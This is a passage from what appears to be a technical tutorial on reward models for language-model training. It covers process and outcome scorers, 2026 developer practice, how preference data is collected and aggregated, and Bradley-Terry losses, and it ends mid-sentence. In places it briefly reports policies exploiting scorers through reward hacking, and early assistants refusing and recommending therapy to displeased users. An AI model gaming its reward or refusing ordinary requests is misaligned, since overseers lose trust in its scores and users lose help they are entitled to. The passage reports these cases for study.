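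The answer of £2 is right, but the second step adds when it should multiply. The mistake doesn't affect the answer here because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, but it would with 3 tickets. Suppose both scorers give the second step a probability of 0.6. The outcome model's loss there is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and training pushes the probability up. The process model's loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and training pushes the probability down.

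An outcome model can still learn indirectly to spot bad steps, because over thousands of solutions most bad steps lead to wrong answers. Its labels are easier to collect, since a program can check the answers, whereas someone or something has to read each line to label the steps.

Scoring a whole solution with a process model requires combining the step probabilities, for example by multiplying them. If the four steps above get 0.95, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is 0.23, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score.

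The idea goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues. They trained a scorer on whether solutions to school maths problems reached the right answer, then used it to choose among many attempts. With the scorer, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model without it. In 2022 Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared supervision of final answers with supervision of each step on the same kind of problem, and introduced the term "outcome-supervised reward model". The two types of supervision led to similar rates of wrong answers, but correct reasoning required either step labels or a learned reward model that imitated them. Their best system cut reasoning errors among solutions with correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

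*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the strongest early case for step labels, using 800,000 labels collected on solutions to competition problems. When each scorer chose from 1,860 attempts per problem, the process model chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model. The 500 test problems are no longer hard for newer models, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 97.3% of them after training without step scores.

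Later evidence made process models look less dependable. ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2025) tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution, or correctly report that there is none. Existing process reward models did poorly on problems harder than their training problems, and general language models prompted to criticise the solution did better.

Choosing among finished solutions also demands less of a scorer than training does, because during training the policy has thousands of steps to find the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the decisions behind several AI projects, lists the reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a learned step scorer invites reward hacking and needs retraining.

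Two lines of work avoid some of this difficulty. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), Cui and colleagues trained a scorer without step labels, using only whether final answers were right. They built its score from the same log ratio as DPO's implicit reward, which splits into a part for each token. They kept updating the scorer as the policy changed, and the policy learned faster than with outcome checks alone. The other line of work involves agents. GSAR rewarded a phone agent after each action, and a tap on a screen is a much clearer unit than a "step" in an argument. But both of GSAR's rewards worked step by step, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from scoring steps and how much from further training.

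Step scores can help training, but they are not a safe default. If a program can check the final answer, it makes sense to start with that check and add step scores only when the policy rarely succeeds or when faulty reasoning matters even if the answer is correct.

### What developers use in 2026

Model reports from 2026 describe using a mixture of scoring methods. In all of them, programs score whatever outputs they can. The reports differ mainly on whether to still use a scalar reward model, which gives one number and no explanation.

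DeepSeek has dropped it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgment, guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria). The policy itself serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to write together. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with few human labels, but a model grading its own work may miss its own errors.

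For general tasks, *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. "Outcome reward model" seems to be used loosely here for a learned scorer of a whole response, and Lambert warns that the term has several meanings. Rules are precise but cover only what someone can write as a rule. Outcome models give steady scores efficiently, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative models resist this better but give noisier scores. For maths, science and code, Z.ai used judge models or other evaluation systems that returned only right or wrong.

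Microsoft AI takes the main reward from running code, a prompted AI judge or a trained reward model, depending on the task. It adds a reward for keeping the reasoning in English and subtracts a penalty for length. The length penalty is proportional to the model's success rate on the problem, which allows longer reasoning on hard problems. For responses of the same length, the penalty is nine times as large on a problem the model solves 90% of the time as on one it solves 10% of the time.

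Combining sources takes some engineering. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a router sends each output to rules, to rubrics or to both, and a language model takes over if a rule fails to run. Computing the judges' scores has become a main bottleneck in such training. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a system that makes teaching materials. For slides, 60% of the reward comes from a model that looks at the slide and 40% from rules that detect problems such as overlapping elements. If the model gives an attractive slide 4.5 out of 5 but the rules give it 2 because its text runs over a chart, the slide gets 3.5. The team also found that a bug had sent a template instead of the user's topic during evaluation, which made the gains from training look bigger than they were.

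| Source of the score | When to consider it | Main cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program check | Known answers, code with tests | Writing good tests and answer keys | The policy passes without doing the task, or neglects what the check ignores |
| DPO | One policy, a fixed set of preference pairs | Collecting pairs; one training run | Good answers can become less likely; no convenient scorer to test or reuse |
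| Scalar reward model | People can judge, and the scores will be reused | Collecting pairs; training and running a second model | The policy exploits superficial patterns |
| Outcome reward model | Choosing among solutions when the answer is unknown | Solutions with checked answers | High scores for lucky answers |
| Process reward model | Faulty steps matter, and steps are easy to define | A label for every step | Poor judgment on unfamiliar, harder problems |
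| Generative reward model | Open-ended tasks with criteria that can be written down | Heavy computing for every score | Noisy verdicts |

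## Collecting human judgments, and deciding whose count

When only people can judge an output, DPO and scalar reward models both need preference pairs from human labellers. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a small contract with a data-labelling company costs about $500,000 and might bring weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer usually throws out much of the early data while the two sides work out what they want, and hopes the labels will improve the model by week four or five. That leaves little time to change course, so a team should decide what to ask and whom to ask before the first batch.

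### Which prompts

Prompts should resemble the requests the policy will get in use. Public collections of language tasks lean towards tasks that are easy to grade. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also trained copies of GPT-3 on two public collections. Labellers preferred these to a copy trained on labellers' own answers to customer-style prompts only 27% and 30% of the time.

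Prompts from real users need some cleaning. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from each user so that heavy users wouldn't dominate the data. They also put all of a user's prompts in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the test results would partly reflect the model's training on other prompts from the same users.

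Who writes the prompt also matters. A labeller judging somebody else's request has to guess what that person wanted, while one who wrote the request knows but may reward answers that flatter the views in it. Lambert lists this as an open question. In a live conversation there is little choice, because somebody has to pick a reply before the next message.

Developers can create some preference pairs without a human judge. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without the rule about the letter. The developer labels the first poem as preferred for the full prompt. A program can confirm that this poem obeys the rule, so the pair costs almost nothing, but the scorer learns from it only about following such rules.

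### Which model's outputs

A reward model can only learn distinctions that appear in its training pairs. Suppose an early policy often writes garbled answers about flat tyres. Labellers reject those, and the reward model learns to spot garbling. Once training has removed the garbling, the answers differ in whether their advice is right, but the old pairs contain few examples of that difference.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, collected comparisons of answers from three sources. Their final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time for answers from a language model with no preference training, 70% when a reward model had picked the best of (usually) 16 answers from that model, and 67% for answers from a series of models trained on reward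 model scores. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so a reward model needs examples of them in its training data.

Bai and colleagues then trained two policies, each using about 44,000 comparisons and the same settings. One used only comparisons from the untrained model, and the other used an even mixture of the three sources. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy. The choice of sources may not explain all of the difference, since the researchers think their labellers probably improved during the project.

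Bai and colleagues also give an example where the outputs didn't match the reward model's training data. It compares two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admits to not knowing and suggests a web search, while the other gives a confident explanation with wrong numbers of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the wrong explanation. They suggest that this may be because researchers had written both answers by hand, while the reward model had learned only from text written by language models.

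Practitioners call labels on the current model's outputs "on-policy" data. Lambert uses the term loosely, for outputs from the same family of models, and says such data works better for RLHF than popular public sets that pool answers from many models. But on-policy labels become outdated as the model changes. Trained models also give less varied answers, so Bai and colleagues showed labellers answers from several versions at once. A developer who wants a reward model to score many companies' models has a reason to pool outputs from them.

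### What to ask

Unlike comparisons, ratings can record that both answers were terrible. But people use rating scales differently, as Ziegler and colleagues found with their 1-to-10 scale. Lambert reports that common practice is to train on comparisons and keep any ratings as extra information.

A comparison can still record how strong a preference is. Bai and colleagues used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, then discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. A scale with an even number of points has no middle, so every judgment yields a usable pair, but some of those pairs reflect arbitrary choices. A tie option avoids recording such choices as preferences.

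Showing labellers more outputs per prompt gives more comparison pairs for the same amount of reading. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine outputs, which gives between six and 36 pairs. But the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry much less information than 36 separate judgments. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits, roughly half of what 36 independent yes-or-no answers could carry. Showing two outputs suits conversations, where the labeller has to choose one reply to continue from.

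What a label means depends on the instructions given to the people who provide it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told people judging code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on those judgments alone scored 54.8% at telling correct programs from incorrect ones on JudgeBench, a test where guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect the instructions are the reason. The labels may suit a team that maintains software but be nearly useless for picking the program that passes the tests.

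Instructions can also require labellers to judge something they can't know. Ouyang and colleagues at first had labellers mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because the answer depended on how a customer would use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how much help labellers need. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and added pairs that people had checked in one of three ways:

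| What the labellers had | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed procedure | 74.2 |

Each group of labels covered different pairs, which alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain in the first row may not be real. The 3.2-point gain in the last row is too large to be explained by the different pairs. Labellers had to use a search engine to check factual claims and an AI assistant to run any code, but they made the final judgment themselves. Wang and colleagues allowed web searches but banned AI tools. A ban keeps another model's preferences out of the labels, but labellers make more mistakes on questions they can't work out unaided.

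### Which labellers, and how to check them

Judging answers to hard questions takes people who know the subject. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Bai and colleagues chose labellers for the quality of their writing because they expected people who wrote interesting messages to judge replies well too. Writing quality was easy to check, but early on about 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so the reward model learned largely from their judgments.

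The labelling company can also affect the judgments. HelpSteer3 used a six-point scale, running from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". Ratings in the subsets labelled through Scale AI peaked at the two points for "better", while those in the subset labelled through Translated clustered around no difference. Easier prompts might explain this, or one company might have trained its workers to give firmer verdicts.

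The usual quality check is to collect several labels for each pair of answers. Wang and colleagues collected three to five, each with a short written reason. They dropped a pair if anybody called both answers invalid, or if the three labels closest to one another differed by more than two points. Otherwise, they averaged those three labels. Suppose four people give −3, 1, 2 and 2, where positive numbers favour the second answer. The −3 is dropped, and the other three average 1.67, which is recorded as 2.

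After this filtering, agreement in HelpSteer3 is very high, at 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Wang and colleagues attribute this to both the filtering and the recruitment. The filtering removes careless labels, but it can also remove labels from someone who noticed a mistake that the others missed.

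### Two early data efforts

InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, both from early 2022, set the pattern for much of this work. OpenAI started without suitable prompts because customers seldom gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions. Labellers wrote the first prompts, some from scratch and some based on what people had written when applying for access. Later prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT in OpenAI's web interface. The data was more than 96% English.

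OpenAI screened its contractors on how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. For potentially harmful requests, OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about the latter two.

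Labellers who made the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with the much lower agreement on the 2019 sentiment labels, because those labellers picked one of four texts. To see whether the reward model had merely learned its own labellers' habits, the researchers split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group and 72.4% on the groups used for training. The reward model therefore generalised well to other labellers, as long as they came from the same hired team.

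Anthropic collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the worse reply. Workers made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons used replies from policies that the researchers retrained roughly every week for five weeks.

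The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted. A reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful reply to a request for help with a bank robbery, for example, is also the most harmful. Training on both worked better, but having workers choose the more harmful reply in the harmlessness data created another problem. After the first turn, each conversation continued from a bad answer, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. Policies learned to refuse, and some early ones recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues recommend having workers choose the better reply for both kinds of data.

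Anthropic's researchers and its workers agreed only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model matched the researchers' judgments slightly more often than the workers did. The workers tended to prefer answers with web links that didn't work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful.

### Larger sets, and labels from AI models

Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model judge harmlessness, guided by a short list of written principles. Wang and colleagues describe two public datasets from other developers in 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which GPT-4 did all the labelling. GPT-4 was more reliable than poorly supervised crowdworkers, but it chose the right answer only 86.0% of the time on a standard benchmark and tended to prefer its own writing.

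HelpSteer3 contains 40,476 human comparisons of answers from 17 language models. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on parts of it, on all of it, and on older datasets, then tested each version on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which check whether a scorer prefers the better of two answers. The best older dataset gave 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench. HelpSteer3's multilingual part gave 82.4% and 69.4%, and its English parts gave 79.9% and 73.7%. Training on all of HelpSteer3 gave only 78.5% and 68.9%, hardly better than the older data. The parts had different labellers and instructions, and a single scalar score apparently couldn't fit them all.

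The English scorer was much better than the multilingual one for training a policy. Training with it raised a Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a chat test with an AI judge, from 62.4 to 87.0. The model reached 69.8 with the multilingual scorer and 80.7 with an older reward model.

Liu and colleagues instead built a very large dataset. They gathered 40 million pairs from public sources, many already labelled by AI models, and kept 26 million. People and AI models first worked through about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, the researchers found pairs that the current reward model got wrong, looked for similar ones in the unchecked data, and had several language models label those. The prompt included similar pairs that people had already labelled. The reward models and other AI models then checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help.

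The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Much of this improvement came from checking the pairs. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs made the reward model no better than training on the small starting set alone. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the discarded pairs and adding them to the training data raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of them had been labelled backwards.

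For one round, Liu and colleagues compared ways of checking the same pool of pairs. Checks by AI models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human checks improved it by 2.3. Showing the AI models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over AI labelling alone. The researchers suggest that their AI judges may not have been good enough, so newer models could do better. AI-only labels can still be useful, as DeepSeek showed when it trained R1's helpfulness scorer on them. When the budget is limited, it makes sense to pay for careful human labels on the pairs a scorer gets wrong, then have AI models use those labels as a guide for similar pairs.

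### What averaging hides

All of this assumes there is a right label to find. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a short answer to some prompt and 40% prefer a long one. Bradley-Terry training looks for the score gap g, short minus long, that maximises

$$0.6 \ln \sigma(g) + 0.4 \ln \sigma(-g)$$

The maximum is where σ(g) = 0.6, so the score gap is g = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, which accurately summarises the data. But any positive gap makes a policy that maximises the score always write the short answer, so the 40% of people who preferred the other answer never get it. The drift penalty reduces this effect a little. If the reference model writes each answer half the time and β is 0.2, the best policy writes the short answer 88% of the time. It would match the 60% split only if β were 1.

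The same gap of 0.41 can arise in different situations. Everyone may be nearly indifferent and pick the short answer six times in ten, in which case always writing the short answer does little harm. Or 40% of people may always need the long answer, because they are beginners and the short one skips a step. These cases look the same in a dataset with one anonymous label per pair.

It also loses how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose the 60% find the short answer slightly better and the 40% find the long one much better. On HelpSteer3's scale, with positive scores favouring the short answer, the average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the long one wins. But averaging assumes that "much better" means the same to everyone, and the difference between Scale AI's and Translated's labellers gives some reason to doubt that.

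Filtering labels by agreement can make a divided group look unanimous. Suppose five people drawn from this population label each pair, all with equally strong opinions. If three choose the short answer and two the long one, keeping only the three labels closest to each other removes the disagreement. Over many pairs labeled this way, most of the five choose the short answer about 68% of the time, and filtering raises the fitted gap from 0.41 to 0.77.

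The result also depends on who is hired. If 90% of one group of users prefer the short answer and 30% of another, equally large group do, then 60% of the two groups combined prefer it.

| Labellers | Share preferring short | Score gap | Highest-scoring answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half from each group | 60% | 0.41 | Short |
| A quarter from the first group | 45% | −0.20 | Long |
| First group only | 90% | 2.20 | Short |
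| Second group only | 30% | −0.85 | Long |

Hiring annotators in proportion to the users makes the average fair in one sense, but it doesn't help people whose preferences are outvoted. With three or more options, majority preferences may not even produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of people rank a brief answer first, a detailed one second and a bulleted list third. Another third rank them detailed, bulleted, brief, and the rest rank them bulleted, brief, detailed. Then two thirds prefer brief to detailed, two thirds detailed to bulleted, and two thirds bulleted to brief. Bradley-Terry training gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, connects this problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no voting rule for three or more options can satisfy a few basic fairness conditions at once.

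In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect feedback on subjective values without bias. Developers can respond in several ways, and each requires them to decide whose preferences to follow.

### Separate scorers for groups

If each group in the table had its own scorer, the first group would get the short answer and the second would get the long one. This requires enough labels from every group and a way to tell which group a user belongs to. It also leaves disagreement within groups, since 10% of the first group wanted the long answer.

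General-purpose scorers are more accurate for some cultures than for others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures. Each prompt has four possible answers, one of them suitable. The best scorer, a large Qwen3 language model acting as judge, averaged 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 83.4% for German and 69.9% for Arabic. Questions about values were the hardest and those about safety the easiest. Because the test assigns each culture one right answer per question, it can't show whether a scorer accounts for disagreement within a country.

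The scorers made some correct choices for poor reasons. The researchers altered answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. Some edits changed the central cultural fact, while others kept it and changed the wording, the language or the explicit mention of the culture. The better scorers reacted mostly to changes in the fact, and the weaker ones mostly to the surface changes.

Training a 7-billion-parameter judge to write down culturally specific criteria before deciding raised its score from 62.6% to 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of the test. Another reasoning judge of the same size reached 75.5% after training on comparable data, so the data probably accounts for more of the improvement than the method does.

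### Personalised reward models

A personalised reward model takes information about the user as well as the prompt and the output. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well scorers predict individual preferences on 2,830 questions from different users. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind more than 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the second kind less than 1.5.

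The best scorer was also Gemini 3 Flash, with accuracy between 72.4% and 75.9% depending on the subject. Even these figures may overstate how well it judges personalisation. Raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6, compared with about 4.9), so a scorer could get many pairs right without any information about the user. In fact, the main test withheld the users' histories. Adding the raw histories made ordinary reward models less accurate, because they had not been trained to handle such input. Having another model first turn the history into a list of likely criteria recovered the lost accuracy and often beat using no history.

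Applying a user's criteria seems easier than inferring them from old questions. A language model that was given the criteria agreed with the human raters on which answer was better for 97.5% of the pairs. Four existing methods for personal or group preferences that had to infer them scored between 49% and 68%, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained for the same comparison scored 58% to 61%. However, the test had only one question per user, and some of these methods normally learn from several.

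A reward model better personalised to each user would score long answers higher for a beginner who wants them. It would also score answers that confirm a false belief higher for a user who wants that, so developers still have to decide which preferences the model should ignore.

### Predicting the whole spread

A reward model can also predict how opinions are distributed instead of giving one number. Suppose everyone rates one answer 3 out of 5, while half of people rate another answer 1 and the other half rate it 5. Both average 3, but a model that predicts the distribution can distinguish them. Training such a model requires several labels for each output, including the disagreements that HelpSteer3's procedure removes. The developer must then decide how to use the prediction. The two answers are equal if the goal is to maximise the average rating, but the first is better if the goal is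 to protect the least satisfied people.

### A written policy

A developer can instead openly set a rule and tell labellers to apply it. In the example, the rule might be to answer briefly, then offer the missing detail. Labellers then check whether the answer follows the rule instead of voting on length, which is easier to agree on. Anyone who dislikes the rule can see what to object to, though the people who write it still choose whose preferences win.

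OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, but this doesn't prove that the models follow it. Lambert points out that the process of turning such a document into labels, and then into a finished model, remains largely unaudited. To check it, outsiders would need the labellers' instructions and all the labels, including those the developer discarded.

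## Training a scorer from comparisons

Training a scalar reward model on preference pairs takes little code, and the loss fits on one line. Lambert says most of the difficulty is in loading the data correctly and spreading the training across many chips.

### From language model to scorer

For each token it reads, a language model computes a vector, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. To predict the next token, the model's last layer turns the most recent token's vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary. To build a scorer, a developer replaces that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. If vectors had only three numbers, a vector of (2, 1, −1) and weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) would give a score of 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2.

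The scorer reads the prompt followed by the answer, and the score comes from the vector at the last token. These models read from left to right, so only the last vector can reflect the whole answer. Software usually pads short texts with blank tokens to make a batch the same length, so Lambert's sample code looks up the last real token in each text. (Reading the score from the padding is an easy bug to miss, because the model still returns a number.)

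Training normally adjusts all the network's weights, though few of them are new. If the vectors have 4,096 numbers, the new layer adds only about 4,096 weights to a model with billions. Nearly all the information about language and the world that the scorer uses comes from the original model.

### The loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that item i beats item j is

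$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r take any value, including negative ones. Dividing the top and bottom by e^{r_i} then gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

In a reward model, the network supplies the scores. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels, and training looks for the network weights that make this product as large as possible. That is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms, so a pair with preferred answer y_c and rejected answer y_r contributes

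$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. Their strengths are e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^0.4 = 1.49, so the chance that a person prefers A is 3.32/4.81, or 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the labeller picked A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the labeller picked B.

Let the gap be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(gap)) with respect to the preferred score and +(1 − σ(gap)) with respect to the rejected score. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative, so it raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one. When the label is A, both derivatives have size 0.31. If training could adjust the scores directly, a step size of 0.1 would raise A's score from 1.2 to 1.231 and lower B's from 0.4 to 0.369, increasing the predicted chance of A from 69.0% to 70.3%.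 When the label is B, training raises B's score and lowers A's, and both derivatives have size 0.69.

If the model already scores the preferred output 5 points above the other, the pair's loss has a gradient of only 0.007 with respect to the score gap, ignoring sign. If the model scores the preferred output 5 points below the other, the gradient is close to its maximum of 1 and the loss is 5.0. One mislabelled pair can therefore affect training more than many correctly labelled ones.

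Training can't adjust each score independently, because the same network produces them all. Each comparison changes the new last layer's weights in proportion to the difference between the two answers' vectors. Anything the vectors share, such as information about the topic, cancels out, so the layer learns from whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, which may be accuracy or merely length.

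### What the loss leaves open

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, so scores for different prompts, such as a request for tyre advice and a request for a poem, need not be comparable. Adding any function c(x) of the prompt x to the score r(x, y) of a response y does not change how well the score fits the data. The network's shared weights limit how scores vary between prompts, but the data contains no labels for checking that variation.

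The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a study from Nvidia (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark of answer pairs. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. A developer can use such a model to keep the best of ten answers to each prompt, but not to keep every answer above some fixed score.

In theory, the missing zero point doesn't matter for training a policy. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every output's weight by the same factor in the earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, and the normalising term Z(x) cancels that factor.

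The loss also can't represent circular preferences, like the earlier ones among brief (A), detailed (B) and bulleted (C) answers, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Each result alone would require a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69. But the gaps a − b, b − c and c − a always add to zero, so they can't all be 0.69.

To see where training ends up, note that the average loss on the A-B comparisons changes with their gap at the rate σ(a − b) − 2/3, and likewise for the other two pairs. Raising a widens the first gap and narrows the third, so at the minimum those two rates must be equal. The same argument for b and c gives

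$$\sigma(a - b) = \sigma(b - c) = \sigma(c - a)$$

Equal probabilities mean equal gaps between scores, and three equal gaps that add up to zero must all be zero, so all three answers get the same score. The average loss stays at ln 2, or 0.693, even with more data, while a model that could predict "two times in three" would reach 0.637.

The circle violates the assumption that each answer has a single strength that determines the outcome of all its comparisons. Bradley-Terry makes the stronger assumption that odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 4 to 1.

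The loss also assumes that labellers make mistakes mainly on close calls. If a tenth of labels are random clicks, a good answer beats even a terrible one only 95% of the time, so the score gap that best fits the labels can't exceed ln 19, or about 2.9. The loss also treats labels as independent and based on one shared set of scores, even though a single labeller may supply thousands of them.

### Is Bradley-Terry needed?

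Chess players play many games, so the Bradley-Terry model has plenty of evidence about each player. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that an answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between rival chatbots, had collected 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. Estimating a separate strength for each of N answers takes on the order of N log N comparisons, but a dataset in which each answer appears once has only N/2.

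The method still works because a reward model computes scores from features of the text rather than estimating a separate strength for each answer. A comparison of two answers about tyres can therefore also improve the scores of answers about bicycle chains. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward varies smoothly with those features, a suitable network trained with this loss approaches the true score differences as the data grows. The guarantee is weaker when one answer is very likely to be preferred, because a small error in that probability then means a large error in the score difference. For example, a 99% chance of being preferred corresponds to a difference of 4.6, and a 99.9% chance to 6.9.

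They then argue that other losses would work as well. A scorer used only to pick the best of several answers has to rank them correctly, but the exact probabilities don't matter. Their alternative splits each pair, labels the preferred answer 1 and the rejected answer 0, and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual answers. The classifier's log odds serve as the score.

The researchers compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used existing reward models in place of human labellers, with error rates from about 5% to 38%. They then used each new scorer to pick the best of 500 answers and measured how much the score from the labelling model improved. The classifiers generally did better, whether they had 5,000 labels or 40,000, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

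Human labels are probably noisier than that. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and labellers erred independently, each labeller would have been wrong about 16% of the time.

Still, these results are not a strong reason to abandon Bradley-Terry. The experiments trained small networks or decision trees on fixed vectors from a language model, whereas developers normally retrain the whole language model. Training a policy with a drift penalty also requires more than the right order, because doubling every score keeps the order but has the same effect as halving β. The classifier is most worth trying for a developer who has noisy labels and only needs to pick among finished answers.

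Sun and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts, which works with either loss. This gave better scorers, but the advantage shrank when the two answers to a single prompt differed more in quality. A person may have no sensible way to rank a poem against advice about a tyre, though a reward model can score both. A developer who already has a rough scorer could instead use it to find answers to the same prompt that differ more in quality, and have people label those pairs.

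### Strength of preference and rankings

The standard loss uses only which answer won. Many labellers also record by how much, and Meta's Llama 2 used this by subtracting a margin m from the gap:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

If the preferred answer is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin could be 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less at larger scale.

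*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduces a scaled loss, which multiplies the standard loss by m instead. This is like including a strong preference in the data m times. The table compares the three losses on a few cases, where m is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better".

| Predicted gap | m | Standard loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
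| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |

The Nvidia researchers object that the margin loss is high even when the model correctly predicts the winner, as in the second row. But how strongly a loss pushes the scores apart may matter more than how large it is. In that row, the margin and scaled losses push with similar force (0.88 and 0.81). They differ more in the first row, where the gap is already 3 and the forces are 0.50 and 0.14. The margin loss keeps widening large gaps, on the assumption that "much better" corresponds to a particular distance between scores.

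A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. If a developer shuffles all the pairs into the dataset, one pass over the data trains on every answer eight times, and Lambert reports that this makes the reward model overfit. InstructGPT's developers instead put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. Averaging keeps a prompt with nine ranked answers from counting six times as much as one with four. Batching the pairs together also lets the model process each answer only once, so it handles nine texts instead of 72.

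The Plackett-Luce model handles a ranking as a series of choices: the best answer from all of them, then the best of the rest, and so on. Say three answers score 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. The chance that the first comes top is

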